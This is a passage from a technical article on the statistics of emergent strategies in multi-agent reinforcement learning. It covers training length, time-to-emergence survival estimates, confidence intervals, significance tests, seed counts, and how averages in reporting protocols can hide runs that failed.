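In the second row, traveling bands look rare after 200 episodes and typical after 400. In the fourth row, they are common after 400 episodes but almost absent at the tests before and after. In the last row, the strategy would seem to appear always if training stopped at 200 episodes, but hardly ever if it stopped at 800. With the defectors' rate at 0.05, none of the cooperators' rates tested gave more than 2 of 10 after 800 episodes.

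Learning rates appear to affect more than the pace of development. If they affected only the pace, dividing both rates by four and training four times as long should give about the same count. The counts are reasonably close for rates of 0.2 and 0.05 after 200 episodes (10 of 10) and 0.05 and 0.0125 after 800 (8 of 10). But they differ widely for 0.1 and 0.05 after 200 episodes (4 of 10) and 0.025 and 0.0125 after 800 (9 of 10). The comparison is imperfect because random exploration reached its minimum at episode 160 in every run, however slowly the agents learned.

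Zhang and Zhao also trained five seeds at each of the two settings with a ratio of four for 1,600 episodes. They tested the policies every 20 episodes, which gave 71 tests per run from episode 200 on. At rates of 0.05 and 0.0125, bands traveled in 64 to 68 of the 71 tests and reversed direction once in each run. At 0.2 and 0.05, they traveled in 21 to 26 tests and reversed three to six times. After 200 episodes, the count for both settings had been 10 of 10.

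When a strategy comes and goes during a run, the number of runs that count as showing it depends on the counting rule. If a run counts when bands traveled in at least one test, both settings score 5 of 5, even though bands traveled in 93% of tests at one setting and 33% at the other. This rule is also easier to satisfy the more often a run is tested. In three long runs with equal learning rates, bands traveled in 1 of 213 tests, so the rule would give 1 of 3, although none of the ten runs tested once, at episode 200, had traveling bands. Requiring the strategy to last for several tests in a row would exclude such brief appearances.

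These results also limit what we can infer from the counts about basins of attraction, because at rates of 0.2 and 0.05 the policies were still changing direction long after episode 200. The count of 10 out of 10 at episode 200 measures how often runs pass through a strategy, not how often they settle on it. Zhang and Zhao accordingly describe their findings as outcomes of finite training and do not claim to know where learning would eventually end.

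### A shared preference for left or right

Each band moves in one direction, even though the ring is the same in both directions. In the ten runs at 0.2 and 0.05, the bands traveled right in six and left in four, which is about what one would expect if chance determines the direction. Across the 50 runs with traveling bands in the main experiments, an average of 96% of cooperators and 86% of defectors moved more often in the band's direction than against it. The cooperators did so even when the patches on both sides looked the same to them.

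A shared preference might cause the bands to travel or merely accompany them. To find out, Zhang and Zhao removed it from the trained policies without any retraining. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that an agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\mathcal{M}$ swaps left and right, the altered policy is

$$\pi^{\text{sym}}(a \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\pi(a \mid s) + \pi(\mathcal{M}a \mid \mathcal{M}s)\right].$$

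The agent tosses a coin before each decision. On heads, it follows its table as usual. On tails, it looks up the mirror image of what it sees and takes the mirror image of the action listed there. It can still move towards a richer patch, but it no longer favours left or right.

This changes about a third of all decisions, and changing that many at random might also break up the bands. Zhang and Zhao therefore compared the altered policies with the original policies with random actions added. They tested each of the ten trained populations from five new starting positions, for 50 tests per setting. Clustering in the table is the variance in the number of cooperators per patch divided by the mean, and is about 1 when agents are scattered at random.

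| Policy | Bands at 0.2, 0.05 | Clustering | Bands at 0.05, 0.0125 | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | 49 of 50 | 14.8 | 50 of 50 | 22.6 |
| Left–right preference removed | 0 of 50 | 7.3 | 2 of 50 | 20.9 |
| Random actions, a third of decisions changed | 4 of 50 | 3.0 | 4 of 50 | 2.5 |
| Random actions, 19% of decisions changed | 40 of 50 | 5.7 | 44 of 50 | 7.2 |

The comparison was necessary because enough randomness also stops nearly all the bands, as the third row shows. But randomness destroys the clusters first. With 19% of decisions changed, the clusters are weaker than without the left–right preference, yet most bands still travel. Removing the preference does the opposite, most clearly at 0.05 and 0.0125, where the clusters remain almost as strong but hardly ever travel. The random actions match only the average number of changed decisions, not the situations in which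 they occur, so the comparison can't rule out every explanation based on noise.

The preference matters mainly in the cooperators. When Zhang and Zhao removed it from the defectors alone, bands still traveled in all 100 tests. When they removed it from the cooperators alone, bands traveled in 38 of 50 tests at one setting and 6 of 50 at the other. They did not test whether an agent that moved against the band would earn less, so it is unclear whether the convention is an equilibrium.

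This mechanism helps explain why training length matters so much for the bands. Clusters appear within the first 20 episodes because any agent can learn to seek richer patches, whatever the others prefer. A band also needs most of the cooperators to favour the same direction. In the long runs at 0.2 and 0.05, this agreement formed, dissolved and formed again in the other direction, and the bands appeared and disappeared with it.

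In Yamaguchi's grid world, small differences between agents play a similar role. All agents share one network, and each agent's inputs include an identifying number. Without these numbers, agents in the same situation must behave identically. When Yamaguchi removed them, the success rate no longer varied with crowding, and the coordinated outcomes disappeared. That test used 25 seeds and only the two smaller grid sizes.

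### Absent, or not there yet?

Hide-and-seek takes far too much compute to run thousands of times. The default agents needed 34 hours of training to reach the fourth of the six stages, in which the hiders learn to defend against ramps. Baker and colleagues still varied a few settings and found that some of the changes stopped the progression.

Baker and colleagues varied the batch size, the amount of experience used for each small adjustment to the networks. The default was 64,000 chunks of ten time steps. With 32,000, the agents needed about as many episodes to reach ramp defence as with the default, but more hours. With 16,000 and 8,000, they report that training "never converged".

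The researchers also varied what the critic, the network that estimates future rewards during training, could observe. By default, it received the full state of the game, including objects that the agent could not see. When they hid these objects from the critic too, the agents never got beyond ramp use, the third stage, with the same amount of computation.

The frequency of ramp defence was zero in these experiments. The agents might never have learned it at those settings, or they might have learned it with more training. Baker and colleagues do not say how long they trained with the small batches. With the restricted critic, the result shows only that ramp defence takes longer to appear than the training run allowed, if it appears at all. Box surfing would also have seemed absent in the default agents if their training had stopped soon after they learned ramp defence.

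In the game where hiders protect food, stopping training too early could make a delayed strategy look like one that never emerges. The hiders learned to trap the seekers in a corner after about 70 billion time steps. They needed only 35 billion without a penalty for going near the walls, and 140 billion when the penalty applied throughout the episode. If all three experiments had stopped at 50 billion, only the version without the penalty would have produced the trap, and the penalty would have appeared to prevent it.

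In another version, food kept reappearing at random places within a central square, and the hiders could protect it by building a fort around the whole square. They learned to do this after 15 billion time steps when the square's sides were a sixth as long as the play area's, and after 45 billion when they were a fifth as long. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders built a small fort for themselves and ignored the food. Baker and colleagues say the hiders converged to this strategy, which suggests it may be a different stable outcome. But a small increase in the square's size had already tripled the training time needed, so the large fort might also have appeared much later.

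The data alone can show that a strategy did not appear within a given number of episodes, but claiming that it never appears also requires a reason to think that learning is over. Sometimes that reason is a proof, as in the pricing model of Chica and colleagues, where firms that stop exploring can keep the same price forever. More often it is only a long stretch without change, such as the 100,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues required before ending a run. This evidence is weaker when agents continue to explore, as they did in hide-and-seek, where long stretches without change separated some of the stages.

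### Reporting when a strategy appears

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises researchers to choose a training length that suits their question, such as how agents learn early on or whether they can reach the best policy, instead of copying it from earlier work. There may be no single right length for studying emergent strategies, so it makes sense to report whether and when the strategy appeared in each run.

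This time to emergence could be the first test in which a run meets the rule for the strategy, provided it also meets the rule in, say, the next two tests. If a run ends before then, its time to emergence is right-censored, which means that only a lower bound is known. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) explains this for programs that hit a time limit, where the limit is a lower bound on the true runtime. Similarly, a run that ends at episode 1,000 without a relay has a time to emergence of more than 1,000 episodes, possibly infinite.

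Leaving out censored runs (those stopped before finishing) gives misleading answers, and so does replacing their missing times with the time limit or ten times the limit. *Run2Survive* (2020), which predicts how long algorithms take to solve a problem, points out that the first approach wastes information and also criticises the second. *SATzilla* (2011), which chooses between solvers for logic problems, instead treats the time at which a run stopped as a lower bound on the time it needed.

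The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool from medical statistics, does the same for the share of runs that have not yet developed a strategy:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

Here $d_j$ is the number of runs in which the strategy first appears at time $t_j$, and $n_j$ is the number of runs still training just before $t_j$ in which it has not yet appeared. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers plan to train the four robots for 1,000 episodes with each of ten seeds, but computer failures end two runs early.

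| Episode | What happens | Runs without a relay just before | Estimated share still without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | A relay appears | 10 | 90% |
| 250 | A relay appears | 9 | 80% |
| 300 | A run fails | 8 | 80% |
| 400 | A relay appears | 7 | 69% |
| 500 | A run fails | 6 | 69% |
| 700 | A relay appears | 5 | 55% |
| 1,000 | Four runs end as planned | 4 | 55% |

The estimated probability of a relay within 1,000 episodes is 45%. It would be 40% (4 of 10) if the failed runs were counted as runs without a relay, and 50% (4 of 8) if they were left out. The four relays appeared after 375 episodes on average, but this underestimates the typical time to emergence because it omits the runs that would have taken longer. The median can only be reported as more than 1,000 episodes, since the estimated share of runs with a relay is still below half at that point.

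An average can still be calculated if it covers only the planned training period. The area under the estimated curve up to episode 1,000 is about 730, so a run spends an average of about 730 of its first 1,000 episodes without a relay. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) uses this measure, the restricted mean, for how long a training algorithm takes to leave a region around its starting point. It also reports the percentage of runs still inside when observation ended. This percentage is needed because, if no run leaves, the restricted mean equals the length of the observation period, which is not an observed exit time.

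The estimator assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to the strategy. Computer failures probably meet this condition. But if researchers stop runs whose reward has levelled off, they may be removing the runs least likely to develop a relay, which would make the estimate too high.

When tests are far apart, the exact episode at which a behavior emerged is also uncertain, a problem that *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) calls interval censoring. At rates of 0.141 and 0.05, bands traveled in 4 of 10 runs after 100 episodes and in all 10 after 200. In the other six runs, the bands probably emerged between the two tests, though they may have formed earlier and disappeared for a while. The time of emergence in these runs is therefore best recorded as an interval.

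Time to first emergence also does not show whether the strategy lasts. For the bands on the ring, it would need to be reported with counts at several fixed training lengths, or with the time at which each run lost the strategy. Which design produces a strategy sooner can also depend on whether time is measured in episodes or hours of computing. Baker and colleagues' network reached ramp defence in fewer episodes than a simpler design but took slightly more hours.

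## How many seeds does a claim about a strategy need?

The number of seeds needed depends on the claim. One run can show that the four robots are able to develop a relay, but it may take more than a thousand to show that a new reward made the relay slightly rarer. The calculations below assume independent runs with the same settings and training length, all judged by a rule chosen in advance.

### Finding a strategy at least once

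One run with a relay proves that a relay can occur, provided that the relay still shows up when researchers replay the saved policies.

Searching for a rare strategy takes more runs. If a strategy arises in a share $p$ of runs, then $n$ runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, researchers need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a strategy at least once, a study needs 5 runs if the strategy arises in half of runs, 29 if it arises in 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. In the stag hunt with $c = -20$, two separate learners reach the stag in at most 8.9% of runs, so at least 33 runs are needed. The exact share of starts that lead to the stag is 0.41%, which raises the number to 724. Ten runs would find the stag with a probability of only 4%.

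A team that trains seeds until one produces a relay, then reports "1 of $n$", will on average overestimate how often relays appear. If the true frequency is $p$, the average reported share is $-p\ln p/(1-p)$, which is 26% when $p$ is 10%. If the team continues until $k$ seeds have produced a relay, with $k$ at least 2, the estimate $(k-1)/(n-1)$ is correct on average.

### Never and always

If none of $n$ runs produced a relay, its true frequency may still be well above zero. The usual upper bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, the frequency at which $n$ runs would have a 5% chance of producing no relay. If every run produced a relay, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of $0.05^{1/n}$.

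| Runs | Strategy in no run: true frequency may be as high as | Strategy in every run: true frequency may be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |

For larger numbers of runs, the upper bound is close to $3/n$.

Three runs are clearly too few for either claim, and even ten leave a lot of uncertainty. On the ring studied by Zhang and Zhao, bands traveled in 0 of 10 runs with equal learning rates and in 10 of 10 when cooperators learned four times as fast. Taken separately, these counts are compatible with true frequencies as high as 26% in the first case and as low as 74% in the second.

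A single run can refute the claim that a strategy always or never emerges, but no number of runs can prove it. A claim that allows exceptions is easier to support. For example, if a strategy emerges in all of 59 runs, we can say with 95% confidence that it emerges in at least 95% of runs.

### Counts in between

The same idea gives an interval for any count, called the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson interval. For 4 relays in 10 runs, the lower limit is 12%, the frequency at which four or more relays would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is 74%, the frequency at which four or fewer would. For 40 of 100, the interval runs from 30% to 50%. Because a two-sided interval divides the 5% between its two ends, its lower limit for 10 of 10 is 69%, slightly below the 74% in the table.

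Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed share. For 10 of 10, this gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which leaves no room for uncertainty after only ten runs. The formula is also unreliable for less extreme counts. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true frequency is 50%, the formula's 95% interval contains it 89.1% of the time with 10 runs, 95.1% with 17 and 90.4% with 18, so adding a run can make the interval less reliable.

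For up to 40 runs, Brown and colleagues recommend two other intervals, Wilson's and Jeffreys's. If a strategy appears in 4 of 10 runs, Wilson's interval is 17% to 69%. The exact interval is wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true frequency. That guarantee is probably worth having for a claim about a minimum or maximum frequency, while Wilson's interval suits a general description.

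Precise estimates take many runs under any of these methods. If the true frequency is near 50%, an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points takes about 97 runs, and plus or minus 5 points takes about 385.

### Did a change remove the strategy?

Researchers often want to know whether a change to the reward or the environment removed a strategy, but small groups of runs can differ even without such a change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs that differed only in their seeds, divided into two groups of five. A standard test of the groups' returns gave $p = 0.0016$, where $p$ is the probability of a difference at least as large arising by chance.

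Fisher's exact test is the usual choice for comparing counts. Suppose the relay appears in 4 of 10 runs with the original reward and in 0 of 10 with a new one. If the change made no difference, any four of the 20 runs were equally likely to be the ones with a relay. Of the 4,845 ways to choose four runs from 20, 210 (4.3%) take all four from the original reward. A two-sided test also counts the equally unlikely opposite result, with all four under the new reward, so the $p$-value is 8.7%.

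| First condition | Second condition | Fisher's two-sided $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.029 |
| 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.087 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.033 |
| 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.17 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.00001 |

With three runs per condition, even the most extreme result misses the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. The last row shows the counts from the ring. Neither count alone establishes "never" or "always", but together they leave almost no doubt that the learning rates matter.

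A test can also miss a real effect. If a strategy truly arises in 40% of runs and the change removes it completely, an experiment with ten runs per condition has only a 37% chance of producing the five or more appearances needed for a significant result. This probability is the test's power. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which requires 16 runs per condition here and 78 for a strategy that arises in 10% of runs.

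Fisher's test is also stricter than its threshold suggests. If the true frequency is 50% in both conditions, a comparison of ten runs per condition gives $p$ below 0.05 only 1.3% of the time. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* attributes this mainly to the small number of possible results, which makes the $p$-value change in large jumps. One common remedy, the mid-$p$ value, counts only half the probability of the observed result, which lowers the $p$-value for 4 of 10 against 0 of 10 from 0.087 to 0.043. Another is an unconditional test, which does not treat the total number of relays as fixed. Such tests tend to be more powerful, according to *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons*. Researchers should choose a test before they see the counts, because the choice can decide whether 4 against 0 is significant.

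The two groups don't have to be the same size. If earlier work found the relay in 40 of 100 runs and it appears in none of ten new runs, then $p = 0.013$. The comparison is fair only if nothing else has changed, including the software.

### Small differences in frequency

Most advice about seeds concerns average scores. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, showed how to choose the number of seeds for comparing two algorithms' performance. In lecture slides, Sigaud, in *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, suggests that 15 seeds are generally enough. The standard formula for 80% power at the 5% level is

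$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs per condition, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the true difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies it to scores with a standard deviation of 5 points. A gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per condition, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99.

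These numbers are far too low for strategies. A strategy is either present or absent in a run, so if it appears with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which reaches 50 points when $p$ is one half. That is ten times the figure in the guide, so detecting a difference of the same size takes a hundred times as many runs. Detecting a 5-point difference around a frequency of 50% takes about 1,570 runs per condition. With 15 runs per condition, researchers can reliably detect only a difference of roughly 45 points, such as 73% against 27%.

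*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the variation before choosing the final number. But if a strategy emerges in 4 of 10 pilot seeds, its true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so it's safer to plan for the largest possible standard deviation unless the pilot count is close to none or all.

Reveron-Fonseca measured how much the number of seeds needed differs between scores and yes/no outcomes. The agents had to find and pick up a red ball in a grid world called XLand-MiniGrid. The study used each of 30 seeds to train one agent with a memory and one without. An agent counted as having acquired the skill once it succeeded on at least 75% of the validation maps in two tests in a row. 26 of the 30 agents with a memory acquired the skill, and none of the agents without one did. The table shows how many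 seeds would give 80% power if each seed were again used to train one agent of each kind.

| Outcome | 20-point difference | 10-point difference | 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average test score | 3 | 11 | 43 |
| Skill acquired, one evaluation | 24 | 93 | 369 |
| Skill acquired, average of three evaluations | 12 | 46 | 183 |

Repeating the evaluation halves the number of seeds needed for the yes/no outcome, because 76% of that outcome's variation between seeds came from randomness in evaluation. For the average score, most of the variation came from training, so three evaluations reduce the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point difference only from 43 to 36.

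The figures of 93 and 369 are probably too low for strategies in general. They rest on the variation in this experiment, where every agent without a memory failed and so contributed no variation. With a 10-point difference, that amount of variation would mean that two agents trained with the same seed had different outcomes in only about 13% of pairs. If the true frequencies were 87% and 77% and the seed had no common effect on the two conditions, the outcomes would differ in 30% of pairs, and the experiment would need 228 seeds.

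More seeds also cannot make up for a lack of test maps. When a claim is about new maps, the variance of the average score gains a term $\sigma^2_{\text{map}}/n_m$, where $n_m$ is the number of maps, and this term does not depend on the number of seeds. For the agents without a memory, $\sigma^2_{\text{map}}$ was 0.091. With 64 maps, the 95% interval would be at least plus or minus 7.4 points even with infinitely many seeds, and narrowing it to plus or minus 5 points would take more than 140 maps. Similarly, a thousand runs of the robots tested in one room would give a precise frequency for that room, but little idea of whether the robots also use the relay in other rooms.

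### Using the same seeds in both conditions

Researchers can sometimes get more out of their runs by training both conditions with the same seeds and comparing the results seed by seed. If $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations in the two conditions and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes for the same seed, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}.$$

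If both conditions have the same standard deviation and paired results have correlation $\rho$, pairing multiplies the number of seeds needed by $1-\rho$. At $\rho = 0.9$, ten pairs give the same precision as a hundred pairs of unrelated runs.

Correlations this high can occur even when many agents learn together. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used a simulated economy in which a government learned to set taxes while 100 households learned how much to work and save. Sharma trained the agents with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Across three government objectives, the correlations between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the government aimed for both high output and low inequality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality between 0 and 1, by 0.039 (paired 95%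 interval 0.027 to 0.052). Treating the same 44 runs as unrelated would have made the interval 4.6 times as wide, and it would have included zero. Without pairing, an interval as narrow as the paired one would take about 21 times as many runs.

Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the economy settles into, and that adding a basic income mostly doesn't change which one. In stag hunt terms, both versions of a run start in the same basin of attraction. Pairing runs by seed should help less when a change moves the boundaries between basins, as researchers hope it will when they try to remove a strategy.

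Pairing does not make the comparison more precise if the correlation is zero, and makes it less precise if the correlation is negative. The correlation may be low because the seed controls different things in the two conditions. For example, adding a robot can shift the sequence of random numbers, so that seed 7 no longer produces the same starting weights for the other robots. On the ring, runs with the same seed were only partly matched, because they shared the agents' placements and the timing of their decisions but not their random actions.

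The standard paired test for a strategy that is either present or absent is McNemar's, which uses only the seeds on which the two conditions disagree. If $b$ seeds lost the strategy and $c$ gained it, the exact test computes the probability of a split at least this uneven in $b + c$ tosses of a fair coin. Suppose a change lowers the relay's frequency from 50 of 100 seeds to 40 of 100. Then $p$ is 0.002 if ten seeds lost the relay and none gained it, but 0.20 if 30 lost it and 20 gained it.

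Pairing seeds helps little when a strategy disappears completely. If 5 of 10 seeds show the strategy in one condition and 0 of 10 show it in the other, five seeds lost it and none gained it. The exact paired test then gives $p = 2/2^5 = 0.0625$, higher than the 0.033 from Fisher's test. Its $p$-value can fall below 0.05 only if at least six seeds change in the same direction. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-$p$ version, which gives 0.031 here. In the paper's 9,595 test scenarios, the mid-$p$ test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%, while the exact test's rate stayed below 4%. To detect a difference of 25 percentage points with 80% power, the mid-$p$ test needed 43 pairs on average, compared with 49 for the exact test.

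### Adding seeds until the result is clear

If researchers get a result of 4 of 10 against 0 of 10, then keep adding runs and repeating an ordinary test until $p$ falls below 0.05, each test is another chance to get a significant result by luck. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) showed in simulations that using a standard fixed-size test this way raises the false-alarm rate above 5%.

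Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the data by dividing the permitted 5% false-positive risk among them. In Snyder and colleagues' method, researchers set a maximum number of trials in advance and check after each trial whether the evidence is strong enough to stop. The team compared two versions of a robot policy for folding a towel, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. Sequential tests could have stopped after 17 to 23 trials per policy. With success rates of 59% and 68%, 100 trials were not enough to decide. Each trial was an attempt by an already trained policy, whereas comparing strategy frequencies would require a new training run for each trial.

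*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) counts training runs, but it compares their scores rather than their strategies. It trains a batch of seeds for each algorithm, tests the difference, and adds another batch if the result is unclear. In one comparison of two algorithms, with up to five batches of four seeds, it reached 82% power using an average of about 12 seeds per algorithm, while ordinary tests needed 15 to reach 80%.

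A simple sequential test for a strategy needs only Fisher's test. Researchers could plan to test the results twice, after 10 and after 20 runs per condition, and require $p$ below 0.025 each time. If the strategy never appears in the second condition, they can stop after the first test if it has appeared in at least 6 of 10 runs in the first condition, since 6 gives a $p$ of 0.011. Otherwise they continue to 20 runs, where at least 6 appearances are again enough, with $p$ at 0.020. If the change completely removes a strategy that arises in 60% of runs, the experiment ends after the first test 63% of the time and takes 14 runs per condition on average. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to graded measures, which for the robots could be the share of boxes passed from one robot to another.

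### Strategies nobody has seen yet

A set of runs also lets us estimate the probability that the next run will produce a strategy not yet seen. The estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, is the number of strategies seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If ten runs produce five relays, three cases of turn-taking and two other strategies that appear once each, the estimate is 2/10, or 20%.

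The reasoning is that strategies seen only once were nearly missed, so if there are many of them, the runs probably missed others. The Good–Turing estimate can be far off when there are few runs. In the experiments by Teiletche and colleagues, the task had only four landmarks, so the correct answer is known. In the first experiment, four seeds chose four different landmarks, so the estimate is 4/4, or 100%, although no landmark was left to discover. In the fifth, all four seeds chose West, so the estimate is zero, although three landmarks were missing. Over all 20 runs, each landmark appeared at least three times, so the estimate is again zero, which is correct.

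Researchers who estimate a zero probability of a new strategy from only a few runs should therefore also report an upper bound. After three runs with the same strategy, the probability that another run will produce a different one could still be as high as 63% (the 95% confidence bound). The estimate also depends on how finely researchers describe strategies. If they record every robot's exact route, every run will probably be unique, and the estimate will be 100% however many runs they train.

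### What the runs cost

Whether these numbers are practical depends on the task. On the ring, 59 runs of 15 seconds each take a quarter of an hour. A hide-and-seek run that stops at ramp defence takes 34 hours, so 59 of them would take 84 days if run one after another on the same hardware.

Evaluating each trained agent more times can sometimes reduce the number of seeds needed. On the laptop that Reveron-Fonseca used, training one agent of each kind took about 11 minutes, and three more evaluations of a trained agent took about one minute. Detecting a 10-point difference in acquired skills would take about 17 hours with 93 seeds and one evaluation of each agent, but only about 10 hours with 46 seeds and three more evaluations of each agent.

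Simulators that run on a GPU or similar accelerator can reduce training time much further. They can advance thousands of copies of an environment at once, and when the networks are small, one chip can train many seeds side by side. XLand-MiniGrid is written in JAX, a programming library that supports such chips, although Reveron-Fonseca ran it on an ordinary processor. Runs trained side by side still count as separate observations if each has its own weights, random numbers and experience.

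If total training time is fixed, using more seeds may mean shorter runs. Twenty runs of 200 episodes take about as long as five runs of 800. The 20 shorter runs give a better estimate of how often a strategy has appeared by episode 200, but researchers would miss one that develops later. Researchers who don't know when a strategy emerges could train a few long runs first, then choose the length for the rest.

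## What do reporting protocols require, and what do papers report?

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard way to test algorithms that train agents to work together for a shared reward. The protocol specifies ten training runs, more than many papers use. But it estimates an algorithm's average performance, not how often its agents learn a particular strategy.

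### A protocol built around averages

For each algorithm and task, the default procedure is:

1. Train ten independent runs for 2 million time steps each.
2. Pause every 10,000 steps and test the current policies on 32 episodes.
3. Report the average return at each pause with a 95% confidence interval, and do the same for any measure specific to the task, such as the win rate.
4. Test the best policies from the whole of training on 320 more episodes. Rescale the returns so that the lowest return of any algorithm on that task becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
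5. Combine the rescaled returns from all runs and tasks into an interquartile mean, again with a 95% interval.

The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, so a few extreme results have little effect on it. Its interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which draws ten runs at random from each task's original ten, allowing repeats, and then recalculates the interquartile mean. This is done many times, and the spread of the recalculated values gives the interval.

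Gorsane and colleagues took the figure of ten runs from Agarwal and colleagues (2021), who studied how to compare algorithms on benchmarks with many tasks but only a few runs per task. Part of their solution was to pool the runs across tasks. Ten runs on each of 14 tasks give 140 results, which may be enough for a fairly precise average over the benchmark. A strategy such as the robots' relay occurs in a single task, so the estimate of its frequency uses only ten results.

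Two other steps can hide differences between runs. In step 3, Gorsane and colleagues describe the interval as one over "independent evaluation runs", their term for test episodes. Such an interval measures how much luck affects the games of trained agents, and it could be narrow even if the ten groups had learned different strategies. In step 4, the moment in training is chosen by its return, so a strategy that comes and goes, like the bands on the ring, may be absent at that moment.

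The protocol also covers only cooperative tasks, a limitation that Gorsane and colleagues acknowledge. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, and the return is weak evidence of which strategies either team has learned.

### What the surveys found

Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published between 2016 and 2022. The number of training runs ranged from 3 to 100, with no clear standard, and most papers used few. Of the papers, 34% gave no measure of uncertainty, 31% gave a standard deviation, and 21% gave a 95% confidence interval.

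Papers also differed in how they combined their runs. About half reported a mean and 19% a median, while 27% did not specify which statistic they reported. Around 4% reported the maximum, which leaves out any failed runs.

*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022. The share of papers that reported no measure of uncertainty was 31%, almost the same as before. The share that gave details of their evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022. The protocol came out during 2022, so few of these papers could have followed it, and these figures don't show that it failed.

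Neither survey covered whether papers counted strategies. Their results do show that many readers could not have worked out the count themselves, because a mean reported without a measure of spread could come from ten similar runs or from two very different groups of runs.

### One average, two kinds of run

A recent single-agent experiment shows how much an average can leave out. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite parts of learning algorithms and kept the versions that trained the best agents. One of their tasks was MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The car loses 1 point per step and an episode lasts at most 200 steps, so a car that never gets out scores −200.

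The rewritten algorithm had a mean return of −178.6 with three seeds and −144.9 with ten. The ten returns, from best to worst, were −120.6, −120.7, −124.4, −124.8, −128.8, −134.7, −141.2, −153.9, −200 and −200. Eight runs solved the task, with an average return of −131, and two failed completely. The earlier set of three happened to include two failures.

| Summary of the same algorithm | Result |
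|---|---|
| Mean of the earlier three seeds | −178.6 |
| Mean of seeds 0, 42 and 123, the three used for the other tasks | −154.0 |
| Mean of all ten seeds | −144.9 |
| Interquartile mean of all ten (two runs dropped at each end) | −134.6 |
| Runs that solved the task | 8 of 10 |

If 80% of an algorithm's runs succeed, 51% of three-seed studies will have no failures, and so no evidence that the algorithm can fail. About 10% will have two or more failures.

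The interquartile mean is no better here, even with ten seeds, because it drops the two lowest results. Those are the two failures, so −134.6 describes only runs that solved the task. Excluding extreme results is useful when a few odd runs would otherwise distort a comparison of algorithms, but if those runs learned a different behavior, it also removes the evidence of that behavior.

Rescaling can also hide the split. Li and colleagues converted returns to a score between 0 and 1, but their limits put −200 near the top of the scale. The original algorithm failed in all ten runs and scored 0.908, while the rewritten one succeeded in eight and scored 0.937. Li and colleagues point out this flaw and rely on the success counts instead. Gorsane and colleagues' rescaling would have avoided it, because it always sets the lowest return on a task to 0.

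On a robot-arm pick-and-place task, the three runs of another rewritten algorithm returned 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. Their mean of 964.7 is 141 times that of the original algorithm, but it is not close to the result of any run. Li and colleagues say that the algorithm finds a solution that only sometimes trains, and they print the individual returns, which show that it trained in one run of three.

The choice of which tasks get more seeds can also affect the overall results. Li and colleagues increased the number of seeds from three to ten only on MountainCar, where the three-seed result had been poor. They disclosed this and gave the original algorithm ten seeds too, and the ten-seed figure is more reliable. But adding seeds only to disappointing results makes the results as a whole look too good, because lucky results go unchecked. With the three-seed figure, the median improvement across the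 four tasks in that group would have been 24% instead of 32%.

### Leaving runs out

The choice of which maps to report can change a conclusion even when every published number is correct. Gorsane and colleagues showed this using existing results for four algorithms on 14 maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in a video game. Over all 14 maps, the QMIX algorithm did better than the VDN algorithm. On a subset of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, the difference disappeared, and VDN seemed to learn from less experience than QMIX.

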